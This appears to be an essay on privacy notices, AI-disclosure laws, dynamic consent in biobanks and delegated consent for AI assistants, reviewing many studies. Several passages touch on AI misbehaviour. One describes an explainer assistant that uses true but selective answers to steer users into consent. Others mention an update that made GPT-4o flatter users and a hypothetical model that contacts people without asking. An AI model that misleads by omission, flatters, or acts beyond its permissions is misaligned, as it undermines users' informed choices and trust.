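In 2008, McDonald and colleagues gave 749 internet users one privacy policy each, with the company's name removed, and asked multiple-choice questions about it. For three companies, some people got the full policy and others got a one-page summary with a link to it. The table shows how many answered correctly when asked whether the company used cookies and whether it could use their phone number for telemarketing.

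| Company | Cookies: full policy | Cookies: layered | Telemarketing: full policy | Telemarketing: layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96% | 86% | 41% | 16% |
| IBM | 86% | 69% | 42% | 33% |
| O'Reilly | 100% | 80% | 26% | 34% |

Only about fifty people saw each version, so the individual figures are rough, but the layered notice did worse in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the layered notice for O'Reilly, which the researchers wrote themselves because the company didn't have one. People answered faster with layered notices and rated them easier to understand, even though their answers were more often wrong.

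This is probably because few readers went past the first page. Microsoft's summary linked to its opt-out page with the words "Web form" but didn't explain what the form was for, and 18 per cent of readers realised that the company offered an opt-out link. The O'Reilly summary described the opt-out on the first page, and 92 per cent of readers realised there was one. If readers treat the first layer as the whole notice, moving a fact to the second layer more or less hides it.

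In 2010, Patrick Kelley and colleagues got better results with a label modelled on the nutrition table on food packaging. The label is a grid of data types and uses. A dark red square means the company uses that data in that way, and a light blue square means it doesn't. Two other colours mark uses that a person can opt out of or must opt into. Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels* reports that the researchers randomly gave each of 764 people the label, a shorter table, a short text, the full policy or a layered notice. The label worked best, followed by the two short versions, and the layered notice was no better than the full policy.

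Readers can find out what a company doesn't do with their data more easily from a grid than from prose. To confirm that a company doesn't sell phone numbers, a reader has to go through its whole policy, but on a grid label she can check one square. Apple's label keeps some of this advantage but has confusing terms and a poor layout. Zhang (2024) tested a colour-coded grid against Apple's label with 200 people, who answered privacy questions faster and more accurately with the grid.

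### Why a clearer notice may not change a decision

Clearer layout helps people who are looking for an answer. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested clearer privacy notices on people who weren't looking for one. Participants took a survey about risky sexual behaviour that appeared to be part of an effort to develop medical treatments. Before the questions, each person saw either one of several privacy notices with the same content or, in the control group, a blank screen. Some notices followed the recommended practices, such as clear headings, concrete examples and active verbs, and others followed few or none.

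The notice plainly stated that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, better drafting made no difference to what people understood, what they disclosed or how satisfied they were with the policy. People who saw only a blank screen were also satisfied. Ben-Shahar had already written a book arguing that such disclosures are useless, so he and Chilton circulated their paper before collecting any data, in case readers suspected them of bias.

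The two main results bear on different questions. If a clearer notice doesn't improve understanding, it doesn't make consent more valid. But if people understand a notice and carry on as before, they may simply think the benefit is worth the risk. Suppose the assistant is worth £20 a month to Helen, and she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each month of a leak that would cost her £300. Her expected cost is £3 a month. A notice that convinces her the chance is 3 per cent raises the expected cost to £9, so she should still install the assistant. The notice hasn't changed her decision, but she now knows more about the risk she is accepting.

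No label would give Helen the 3 per cent figure, however. A label lists what an app collects, but she needs to know what will happen to her as a result. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment and concludes that people who care about privacy often give data away because they are uncertain about the risk. On this account, they are making reasonable choices with incomplete information rather than giving in to temptation.

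People may also think they have already agreed, which gives them little reason to study a company's notice. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from Google's and Facebook's policies, some vague and some explicit. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the wording had no measurable effect. Many participants found Google's analysis of their email creepy but believed they had authorised it, even if they had read a version that a judge had found too vague to establish consent.

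*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* found only a weak connection between understanding a privacy policy and agreeing to it. Parents who saw a slide summary after the policy did best on their first attempt at a quiz about it, but only 41.7 per cent passed, not significantly more than with plain text. Of the parents who failed and were allowed to consent anyway, 97.3 per cent did. The parents were only imagining that their child wanted the learning app, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real request.

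Putting details one click away also depends on people clicking. In one version of an experiment by Svirsky (2025), participants had to click to learn the privacy setting before choosing between privacy and 50 cents. Forty per cent chose privacy before a data scandal, 58 per cent during it, and 46 per cent forty days later. More people clicked during the scandal, even though the information had been equally easy to get all along.

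Notices seem to have more effect when people are comparing products. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, a short "Privacy Facts" display helped shoppers choose apps that requested fewer permissions. Aviv and others ran an online study of 1,505 people in January 2023 and found that many entries on Apple's labels made an app seem riskier and made people less willing to install it.

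Download figures support the same conclusion. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps, which had no privacy labels at the time. After an app's label appeared, its weekly iPhone downloads fell by an average of 14 per cent relative to Android. The fall was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked people as for apps that didn't, and smaller for popular apps with few substitutes. In April 2021, Apple also began requiring apps to ask permission to track people. This made it harder to advertise apps to iPhone owners, so the labels may not account for the whole fall.

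Someone choosing between two torch apps loses nothing by taking the one that collects less data. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants had only one survey to consider. Once Helen has installed her assistant and connected her accounts, she is more like those participants, so a label would help her most while she is still comparing assistants.

### Whether the labels are accurate

Inaccurate privacy labels can mislead shoppers. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps and found mismatches in about a third of the disclosures, usually because the label left out something in the policy. More than 90 per cent of the apps had at least one mismatch.

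The larger figure is less informative than it looks because a language model read the policies and could have made mistakes. Each app required 28 comparisons, one for collection and one for sharing in each of 14 data categories. If the model got 5 per cent of them wrong at random, about 76 per cent of apps (1 − 0.95²⁸) would have at least one false mismatch. But random errors at that rate couldn't explain disagreement in a third of all comparisons.

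*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies between label and policy in 53 per cent of 7,770 popular games and 61 per cent of 1,711 other apps. It also examined the games' code for requests that could reach sensitive data, such as location or financial details. The policies covered 66.8 per cent of these requests and the labels 36.4 per cent. An app may never make a request that is in its code, so some of the gap may be harmless. Studies of what apps actually do have also found problems. Kesler (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of sampled apps in the two stores did not comply with their own disclosures.

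Some developers may not know what data their apps collect, because they build them partly from other companies' code. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found that developers were much more likely to falsely deny collection on their labels when outside code was responsible for it. The company behind Helen's assistant could have the same problem, since the assistant relies on other companies' tools and agents.

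### A first layer for Helen's assistant

Suppose that the company does know what its assistant does and wants to tell Helen honestly. It might write:

> This assistant is software, not a person, and it makes mistakes. It can read your email, calendar and messages, including what other people write to you, and it remembers what it reads. It can write to people in your name and spend money with your card. We earn commission on some journeys it suggests. We train our models on your chats unless you say no. We will change how it works. You can turn off any permission or delete your data at any time.

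These 86 words take about twenty seconds to read, and Helen would learn much more from them than she did from her four switches. But each sentence leaves out something she might care about.

| In the notice | Left out |
|---|---|
| It remembers what it reads | Whether turning off the email switch deletes what it has already read |
| It reads what other people write | Whether the company's reviewers might see a parent's message about a child |
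| It can write in her name | Whether it can accept another company's terms for her |
| It can spend her money | What she can claim if it pays the wrong person |
| The company earns commission | How much commission affects the order of the trains |
| The company will change it | Whether she will hear in time to leave, and who gets her data if the company fails |

Adding a fifteen-word sentence on each of these would double the length of the notice, and each sentence would raise further questions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this dilemma the transparency paradox in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). A notice that covers every use of data and every exception is too long for people to read or understand, but one short enough to read leaves out details that matter.

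Layers don't resolve the paradox if readers stop at the first one. Nissenbaum preferred to rely on the norms of each setting. A patient can talk freely to a doctor without reading a privacy policy, because she has a fair idea of what doctors may do with what she says, and law and professional duty bind them to it. If similar norms governed assistants, a notice would need to cover only departures from them. Helen expects an assistant that books trains to see her calendar, so the company could leave that out of the notice and use the space to tell her about its reviewers.

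The company would need to find out what surprises people. It could ask a sample of new users what they think the assistant does, then correct their most common serious mistakes in the first layer. Some people would still miss these corrections, as Owen Pryce missed the sentence about memory. A reminder the first time the assistant used an old chat might have corrected his misunderstanding, since he would have seen the memory in use.

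### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Legislators have been more eager to require the first sentence of the draft than any other. The table shows the main rules in force in December 2026.

| Rule | In force since | Who must tell people | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
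| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; always for users known to be minors, with a reminder at least every three hours |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues |

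Article 50 also requires organisations that use emotion-recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. But the Act only counts a system as emotion recognition if it uses biometric data, such as a face or voice. So the duty doesn't apply when Helen's assistant works out from her typed messages that she is worried about her mother.

Telling Helen that her assistant is AI adds little, because she knows she installed software. The disclosure matters more to the parents of her students. A mother who gets an email signed "Helen" can't tell whether Helen wrote it, approved it or never saw it. Article 50 arguably covers an assistant that carries on the correspondence itself, but the two state laws are aimed at AI companions and exempt many ordinary work tools. A line at the bottom such as "Written by Helen's AI assistant; call me if it's urgent" would tell the mother who wrote the email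 and that she can reach Helen directly.

Owen's companion app is the sort of product the state laws were written for. If he lives in New York and talks to it for an hour every night, he will see the same notice 365 times a year and never reach the three-hour reminder. Experiments on other repeated messages suggest he will soon stop noticing it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people permission warnings on their phones for three weeks. People heeded the warnings less and less, although the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

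Even if Owen notices a reminder that he is talking to an AI, it may not protect him. He already knows the companion is software and is attached to it anyway, and Tomaino's studies suggest that people who know they are talking to an AI may resist its arguments less. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that constant reminders that their confidant isn't real could distress isolated users. It would be more useful to remind Owen of something he might have forgotten, such as "we keep these chats, and you can delete tonight's".

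### An assistant that explains its own terms

A notice has to give everyone the same few facts, but an assistant can answer each person's own question. Helen could ask the assistant whether it would ever show a parent something from her mother's letters, and get a reply in seconds. This offers a way round Nissenbaum's paradox, because the details can stay in a long document until someone needs one of them. But asking only helps people who think to do it, and Owen didn't know there was anything to ask about.

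*Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems* (Jaggi, Carli and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a health assistant that presents consent in sections, each with a summary and an example. Weeks later, the assistant might ask the user how long it keeps her data, correct a wrong answer, and let her confirm or change her consent. This could catch mistakes that a quiz on the first day would miss. But if she rejects any section, the assistant stops working, so the better explanations don't give her more choice. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the design improves users' understanding.

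People want different things from an assistant that explains privacy policies. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), people used such assistants when choosing virtual-reality apps. Some ruled out apps with bad privacy scores even if they liked them, while others said usefulness would still decide their choice. A good assistant should serve both groups without pushing either towards the other's choice.

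The company's interests make this harder. It earns more if Helen agrees, and it trains and instructs the assistant that explains the terms to her. Jaggi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could persuade people to accept terms they don't fully understand, and it could do so without lying. If Helen asks what happens when she turns off the email switch, the assistant could reply, "I'll stop reading your email straight away." That is true and reassuring, but it omits that the assistant will keep what it has already read.

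As safeguards, the assistant could show the relevant clause beside each answer, and the company could keep a record for regulators to inspect. The law can also hold companies to what their software tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. But that passenger knew he had lost money, and Helen might never find out that an answer was one-sided.

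An outside tester could check the company's explainer for bias by randomly assigning new users to it or to an independent one. The tester would then compare how much each group understood and how many people refused each permission. If users of the company's explainer understood less and agreed more often, the company should not use it to obtain consent.

### Notice without consent

Short notices have had modest success at obtaining informed consent, but Susser argues that this is the wrong standard for judging them. A person who consents gives up a right and takes on responsibility for what follows, so she needs to know a lot. Much less information can still be useful to her for other purposes, and a company that isn't relying on her consent has less reason to cover every possibility in the notice. Susser assumes that the law would already forbid plainly harmful uses of data, so nobody's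 safety would depend on reading the notice.

A notice can help someone protect herself. If Helen learned that the company sends email to an outside firm for processing, she could keep her mother's hospital letters in a separate account. A notice can also alert people to a decision they may want to challenge. Susser discusses officials who use software to decide when to stop someone's welfare benefits. A person who doesn't know that software was used this way can't ask for the reasons or contest them.

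Regulators and campaign groups can read notices on users' behalf, because they have lawyers and engineers who can understand a long policy. Writing a notice can also change what a company does. A 1999 American law required banks and other financial institutions to send customers yearly privacy notices. The notices were barely readable, but Susser cites the legal scholar Peter Swire's finding that, to write them, many institutions had to investigate for the first time how data moved between their own departments. Many then changed practices they had discovered.

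The studies of app-store labels partly support this argument. Researchers could catch thousands of developers in contradictions because the labels required them to make specific public statements. A false label also gives a regulator something definite to act on. But Silva and colleagues say that enforcement usually starts only after a user complains, and users can rarely complain if they don't know what an app collects.

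Susser's main worry about his own proposal is that notices could shield companies from scrutiny, because some people take the existence of a privacy policy as a sign that a company protects their privacy. He hopes that simpler notices would prevent this misunderstanding. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results give reason to doubt this, since their participants were content with a clear notice that their answers would be sold.

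His case is stronger for notices that experts read. Having expert readers also eases Nissenbaum's paradox, because the short notice and the long one can have different readers. Helen needs the 86 words, and the company can put the other details in a document for regulators and consumer groups, provided those readers have the staff to check it and the power to penalise the company if it is false.

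## Dynamic consent

The short notice for Helen Marsh's assistant included the sentence "We will change how it works", which gave her almost no information about the changes she would be accepting. Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they began to store blood and tissue for studies that nobody had planned yet. One of their solutions was dynamic consent, in which people review, change and withdraw specific permissions over time, usually through a website.

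### Agreeing to research that nobody has planned

A biobank keeps samples and health records from many people so that different research teams can use them for years. Someone who gives blood today may contribute to a 2040 study of a gene that nobody has identified yet. Under specific consent, which *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* describes as the traditional model, researchers ask participants for permission before every study, so a biobank would have to trace thousands of people each time. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, point out that this is expensive and that researchers may lose many participants they can't find.

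Many biobanks therefore rely on broad consent, a single agreement to a range of future uses within stated limits. *Medical research with human samples and health data* (Bruns and Winkler, 2024) explains that participants can withdraw at any time and that researchers are responsible for staying within the limits. Critics object that nobody can make an informed decision about studies they know nothing about. Kaye and colleagues add that the main danger may be to privacy, because richer data makes it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous records.

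| | Specific consent | Broad consent | Dynamic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | One study | A range of future research | A mix of broad and specific permissions |
| When a new study comes up | Researchers ask again | Researchers check that it falls within the limits | The person gets a request, a notice or nothing, depending on their settings |
| If the person objects to one use | They refuse that study | They usually have to leave the biobank | They change one permission |

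### From first choices to withdrawal

Suppose Owen Pryce joins a biobank for people with the illness he hides from his wife. On a platform like the one Kaye and colleagues describe, he could agree to all university research, ask to decide case by case about drug companies, and choose email instead of letters. The biobank decides which options to offer. For example, CHRIS, a health study in a rural district of northern Italy, requires participants to accept the storage of their samples but lets them choose whether other institutions receive their data and what happens to it if they die (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022, *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*).

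The software then attaches Owen's choices to his data in a form other computers can read, so a laboratory that receives the data can see what he has permitted. Kaye and colleagues also describe a kind of encryption that would let the laboratory analyse the data without decrypting it.

When researchers propose a new study, somebody has to decide whether Owen's existing consent covers it. In CHRIS, a committee decides, and staff contact participants again if the study falls outside their consent, according to Eurac Research, which runs CHRIS. RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, emails participants about the change and sets the new permission to "no" until they opt in, according to *The RUDY study* (Teare, Hogg and colleagues, 2017). If Owen ignored such an email, the researchers couldn't use his data for the new purpose.

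If Owen later decides that he no longer wants drug companies to use his sample, he can change only that permission. After such a change, RUDY keeps the sample but stops making it available for that research, according to *The RUDY study platform*. The change doesn't affect data that RUDY has already anonymised. Owen could also leave the biobank and ask it to destroy his sample, but his data would stay in studies that researchers had already finished.

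### How people have used the platforms

Four projects have published figures. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) assessed CTRL, an optional website for Australians who had already joined a study of genetic heart conditions. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) describes ATHENA, another Australian project, which tried its platform on people who had agreed to hear about further research.

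| Project | Uptake | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 91 of about 600 registered | 78% logged in only once, and nobody changed a choice |
| CHRIS | All 13,393 participants used it | 22 changed a choice between 2011 and 2018 |
| RUDY | 566 had joined by January 2017 | Renewing consent after one change to the study took two weeks |
| ATHENA | 44 of 99 people selected logged on | 22 registered for a new trial |

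Uptake seems to depend on how the platform reaches people. To use CTRL, people had to answer a separate invitation, and most ignored it. Everyone in CHRIS filled in the online form at the study centre, where an assistant could help.

Few people came back to either platform to change anything. In CTRL, 58 people had asked to be told every time researchers shared their data. By the time of the evaluation, 50 of them had received at least one notice, and none had logged in again. Fifty is a small sample, but if 6 per cent of people returned after a notice, the chance that none of the 50 would return is only about 5 per cent (0.94⁵⁰).

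In CHRIS, 22 people changed a choice, or about one in 600. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the first consent, so many may have been secondthoughts rather than responses to new research. The people who changed nothing may have been content with their choices, or may have forgotten that they could change them. In a 2014 survey, CHRIS participants said they valued being able to change their choices. It is reasonable to want a right that one doesn't expect to use, but this right protects only people who notice a reason to use it.

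There is no good evidence yet that dynamic consent improves understanding. Haas and colleagues found no significant difference in knowledge, trust, satisfaction or regret between people who used CTRL and people who didn't, but too few answered the surveys for a reliable comparison. Most CTRL users didn't finish a three-minute introductory video. CHRIS replaced its assistants' spoken explanation with a film, which cut the time assistants spent explaining from about 20 minutes to 5. Participants asked fewer questions, which the assistants took as a sign that understanding had improved, but this is weak evidence.

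The effects of dynamic consent on drop-out and cost are also uncertain. CHRIS recruited 77 and 86 per cent of the people it approached for two smaller studies, but it had no comparison group with broad consent. Teare and colleagues estimate that a process that took two weeks in RUDY could have taken six months on paper, though they don't say how many participants answered. Kaye and colleagues expected such savings to offset the price of the software in the long term. Haas and colleagues question how much to invest in platforms that people hardly use.

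None of the four projects randomly assigned people to dynamic or broad consent. Lay, Gasparini and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent*, found only 12 studies up to May 2023 of participants' or researchers' experience. Most were qualitative, and the reviewers concluded that nobody had yet properly measured the effect of dynamic consent on recruitment or retention.

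### The case for broad consent

Bruns and Winkler doubt that dynamic consent respects people's autonomy any better than broad consent. If participants know too little under broad consent, a biobank can send them news without asking them to decide anything. More decisions may not help even if participants have too little control, because some choices are random, ill-considered or even morally objectionable. Bruns and Winkler suggest considering an opt-out system, like the one planned for the European Health Data Space, with strong safeguards and public involvement.

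The point about information is convincing, and UK Biobank already combines broad consent with regular updates. The point about control is weaker. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood doesn't have to satisfy her doctors that she has thought about it carefully, and it isn't obvious why a participant should need a better reason to keep her blood out of a study. Bruns and Winkler could reply that a biobank can honour every refusal without asking participants before each study whether they want to refuse.

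About 82 per cent of CTRL's users let universities use their data, but only 45 per cent let companies use it. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden this difference. Most users made these choices on their first visit, so the result supports offering people several options at the start more than it supports asking them again later.

Another objection is that repeated requests tire people out. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that consent stops being valid once it becomes routine. Kaye and colleagues answer that anyone who doesn't want repeated requests can give broad consent and change their mind later. But people who choose broad consent then depend on the biobank's oversight for protection.

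Many participants seem comfortable with this. *The research relationship* (2025) found that biobank participants thought the biobank should be responsible for decisions about research, and didn't seek control through their consent. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* found that participants in EXCEED, a long-term health study, were content with the broad consent they had given, largely because they trusted the study. Helen has less reason to trust an AI company, since no ethics committee reviews what it does with her letters and it may profit from new uses of them.

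### A record of permissions and memories

Helen's dynamic-consent page would list what her assistant may do, what it remembers and where it learned each thing. One entry might read "May spend up to £80 a month on train tickets, until 1 June", and another "Your mother has a scan on 12 May, from a hospital letter, used only for planning journeys". Helen could change or delete either entry and still use the assistant.

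Judging by CTRL's users, she probably wouldn't visit the page often. Expiry dates would protect her even if she never visited it. Her permission for the assistant to read her messages could end after three months without use, and the company could delete the memory of the scan once the date had passed. But if the permission to pay her mother's carer expired while Helen was on holiday, the carer might go unpaid. The assistant should ask her about renewing a permission like that well before it ends, and the company could limit automatic expiry to permissions she has stopped using.

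Kochar and colleagues built a working example of the next step, which is to ask for consent again when something changes. In their example, a user agrees to let a productivity assistant access files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. The software compares the new tools with a record of what the user agreed to, and keeps both off until the user approves them. Without this check, both tools would work immediately.

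Making Helen's choices follow her data to other companies is harder than making Owen's follow his sample. Kochar and colleagues found that the two main standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers put the preferences in a general-purpose field. In one test, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that honoured the user's preference stopped recording the agent's requests, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed.

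### When to ask again

Anthropic issued about six versions of its privacy policy a year. If all five of the companies behind Helen's assistant and connected accounts did the same and asked her to approve each version, she would get about thirty requests a year. She would soon stop reading them, as people stop reading permission prompts. The companies should ask again only when a change is material, which a rule could define like this:

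A change is material if it lets the assistant do something the user has not permitted, sends her data to a new kind of recipient or uses that data for a new purpose, or would probably lead a reasonable person in her position to reconsider a permission. The new power or use of data stays disabled until she agrees, and the assistant otherwise works as before.

The reference to a reasonable person comes from the test for disclosing medical risks in *Canterbury v. Spence*. The other conditions need less judgement, so a company would find it harder to argue its way around them. If one policy change in ten were material, Helen would get three requests a year.

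For most model updates, the company wouldn't need to ask Helen for consent again. A new model that writes better emails but otherwise behaves like the old one gives her no reason to reconsider. The company could check for other differences by giving both models the same thousand test tasks. If the old model contacts somebody without asking in five of them and the new one does so in forty, the change is material, because Helen might well want to reconsider letting it send email. Until she agrees to the new model, the company could keep her on the old one or make the new one show her every email before sending it.

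Tests can miss a material change, as OpenAI's did when an update made GPT-4o start flattering its users. A company that discovers such a change after release should tell users at that point and offer them the earlier version if it still can.

**A new data recipient.** If the company moves Helen's letters from one storage firm to another under the same restrictions, it only needs to notify her. When she asks for a hotel room, the assistant can give the hotel her name and dates, because her request covers that. But if the company wants to send her travel history to an insurer, it must wait for her to agree, because the insurer is a new kind of recipient with a new purpose. Her agreement wouldn't cover what her pupils' parents have written to her.

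**A new power to spend** is always a material change. Helen may have let the assistant buy train tickets, but that doesn't permit it to pay bills or start subscriptions. The best time to ask her is when there is first something to pay for, with a spending limit she can change. Raising the limit would need new consent, but buying a more expensive ticket within the existing limit wouldn't.

Somebody must also decide whether a change meets the rule. In CHRIS a committee decides, but an AI company would be judging its own changes, and it would have an incentive not to ask for consent because every request gives users a chance to refuse. The company could at least publish a list of the changes it considered immaterial, with its reasons, so that regulators and researchers could challenge its decisions.

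### What current products offer

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the privacy policies, help pages and developer documents of leading technology and AI companies. They counted 788 controls in 30 AI products from 18 companies, an average of about 26 per product. The totals in the table vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

| Control | Products that documented it |
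|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Set how long the company keeps data | 16 of 30 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

The audit covers what companies documented and doesn't test whether the controls work. Michael and Roesner's tests of commercial agents show that a control can exist without doing what its name suggests. Kochar and colleagues also worked from the United States and used a language model to find pages, which they checked by hand, so they may have missed some controls. The 15 products without an advertising opt-out don't necessarily sell or share data for advertising.

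Only 40 per cent of the controls had a stated default setting. This is a serious gap because hardly anyone in CTRL or CHRIS changed a choice after making it. If AI users behave similarly, most of them will keep the default, and they often can't find out what it is.

### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

When Helen withdraws a permission, the company has to stop relying on it. The company's earlier actions were still permitted when it took them, and some are hard to reverse.

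Stored chats are the easiest to remove, though deletion may take time. Even chats that users mark as temporary can stay on company servers for 24 hours at Perplexity, 72 hours for Google's Gemini and 30 days for Anthropic's Claude, according to Kochar and colleagues. OpenAI may keep deleted chats for longer than its usual 30 days if the law requires it. Deleting a chat at one company also doesn't remove copies that an agent has already passed to another company.

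An assistant's profile of a user can remain after the user deletes the chats it was based on. Suppose the assistant has concluded from two hospital letters and a card payment to a carer that Helen's mother is getting worse. If Helen deletes one letter, the conclusion may stay in memory because nothing links it to the letter. If the assistant recorded the sources of each conclusion, it could reconsider the conclusion when Helen deleted one source and remove it when she had deleted them all. Helen should also be able to delete the conclusion directly, since she may want to keep the letters.

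An assistant often can't undo a completed action. It can cancel a payment due next week and perhaps get a refund for a train ticket, but it can't take back an email that a parent has already read. After Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a buyer, changing a privacy setting couldn't undo the disclosure. For actions like these, asking the user beforehand protects them far more than letting them withdraw consent afterwards.

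Training is the hardest to reverse. Training on Helen's chats slightly changes a huge number of values in the model, which other people's data changes too, so the model has no separate entries for her chats that somebody could delete. The surest remedy is to train the model again without her chats, but no company is likely to do that for one user. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data among several smaller models and combining their answers. With twenty such models, a deletion would mean retraining only one, which is about a twentieth of the work. But a model trained on a small part of the data usually performs worse, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

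Researchers have also tried unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on language models. Most reduced how much of the unwanted text the models could reproduce, but all but one revealed a lot about which texts had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Unlearning may have improved since, but a company shouldn't promise to remove a user's data from a model unless it can show that its method works.

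A delay before training would make withdrawal more useful. If the company waited sixty days before it trained on a chat, Helen could keep the chat out of the model by deleting it during that time. After that, withdrawing would only keep the chat out of future training. The company should tell her about this limit when it asks for permission to train, because her answer might depend on whether she can reverse it.

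## Letting software agree or refuse on a person's behalf

Helen Marsh would get only a few requests a year if she dealt with five companies and they asked again only about material changes. But her assistant may deal with hundreds of hotels, shops and ticket sellers that she never visits herself. Under delegated consent, software answers the requests on her behalf. Her browser could send every website the same refusal, a model could predict what she would choose, or her assistant could read each company's terms and accept them in her name.

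### From P3P to Global Privacy Control

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the web's main standards body published in 2002, let a website describe its data practices in a form that browsers could read and compare with the user's settings. Kochar and colleagues explain that few websites adopted P3P because nothing enforced it. A company risked putting visitors off if it described its practices honestly, and it risked little by publishing nothing.

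Do Not Track was simpler. The browser added a line to each request asking the website not to track the user. Companies could ignore it, and it failed as P3P had. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn the signal on by default, advertisers objected that a default didn't express anyone's choice. That was a fair point about consent, but advertisers were themselves treating users' silence as permission to track them.

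Global Privacy Control sends much the same kind of message, but businesses covered by California's Consumer Privacy Act must treat it as an opt-out from the sale and sharing of the user's data. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over the signal. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case partly about ignoring it. From 2027 California will require every browser to offer the signal. Kochar and colleagues report that compliance is improving slowly.

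A fixed signal suits refusal better than agreement. Helen can refuse to let a website sell her data without understanding its advertising business, because refusing gives the company no new permission. To agree, she would have to know what she was permitting, which differs from one website to the next.

### How a signal gets lost between agents

On the web, a single browser sends all the user's requests, so it can attach the signal to every one. But an assistant may pass part of a job to a travel company's agent, which makes its own requests. If that agent doesn't copy the signal, the hotel receives Helen's name and dates with no sign that she refused anything. If there are four hand-offs and each company passes the signal on 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it reaches the last company is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

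Kochar and colleagues built a trip planner that attached the user's preferences to every message between agents. With the preferences attached, the software at the end of the chain stopped saving the trip to the user's profile, and the user still got the same itinerary. In another of their examples, a patient asked about a blood pressure reading. When no preferences were attached, the conversation also went to an analytics log, a training dataset and a pharmaceutical advertising platform. Blocking all three did not change the answer.

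These prototypes show that agents can pass a signal on, but the law may have to require companies to make their agents do so, as it did with browsers. Compliance is also hard to check. A user can look at what her agent has stored if it runs on her own computer, but if it runs on a company's servers, she has to trust the company.

### Predicting what the user would choose

A fixed signal can't distinguish a hotel that needs Helen's phone number from one that merely wants it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could learn to make such distinctions. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a future personal assistant. Participants read short invented scenarios and answered 20 questions about sharing data with the assistant's tools. For each item of data, they could choose "always share", "never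 share", or a yes or no that applied only until the assistant asked again.

The researchers then gave a language model each person's age group, education, attitudes to privacy and AI, and some of their answers. They added suggestions from a second system, which looked for people who had answered similarly. The combined system matched 85.1 per cent of people's answers to questions it had not seen.

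For comparison, a program that said yes to everything would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were "always share". The researchers' system was right only 66.9 per cent of the time when it had none of a person's earlier answers to learn from, though it identified most of the refusals. Its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent once it had the person's answers to one to four scenarios.

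Suppose Helen's assistant needs 20 decisions a day about sharing her data, or 600 a month, and she would refuse as often as the participants did. At the error rates in the study, she could expect these mistakes:

| What Helen would choose | Decisions a month | Error rate | Mistakes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 184 | 15.2% | 28 items shared against her wishes |
| Allow | 416 | 14.8% | 62 items wrongly withheld |

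The 62 wrong refusals would be a nuisance, and some would stop a booking from going through. The 28 wrong disclosures, almost one a day, are worse because Helen can't take them back. The system could instead decide only when it was confident. In the study, it was confident about 25.9 per cent of requests and decided 94.4 per cent of those correctly. Helen's assistant would then make about nine mistakes a month but leave her about 15 requests a day to answer herself.

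The system was most accurate where mistakes matter least. It always predicted correctly whether people would share their hobbies and fitness goals, but it was right only 59.1 per cent of the time about payment details, where it refused 87.5 per cent of the requests that people would have allowed. It was also less accurate for people who drew sharp distinctions between kinds of data. One participant generally shared data about travel and health but not about money or shopping, and the system predicted that person's answers no better than chance.

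The test also left out every answer in which a participant asked for another chance to decide. Participants gave such answers more than half the time on average, even when a task needed the data. The accuracy figures therefore cover only decisions that people were willing to make permanent. Some of those decisions may also have been mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time, and a system that learns from such answers will copy the error.

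### Whether a correct guess is consent
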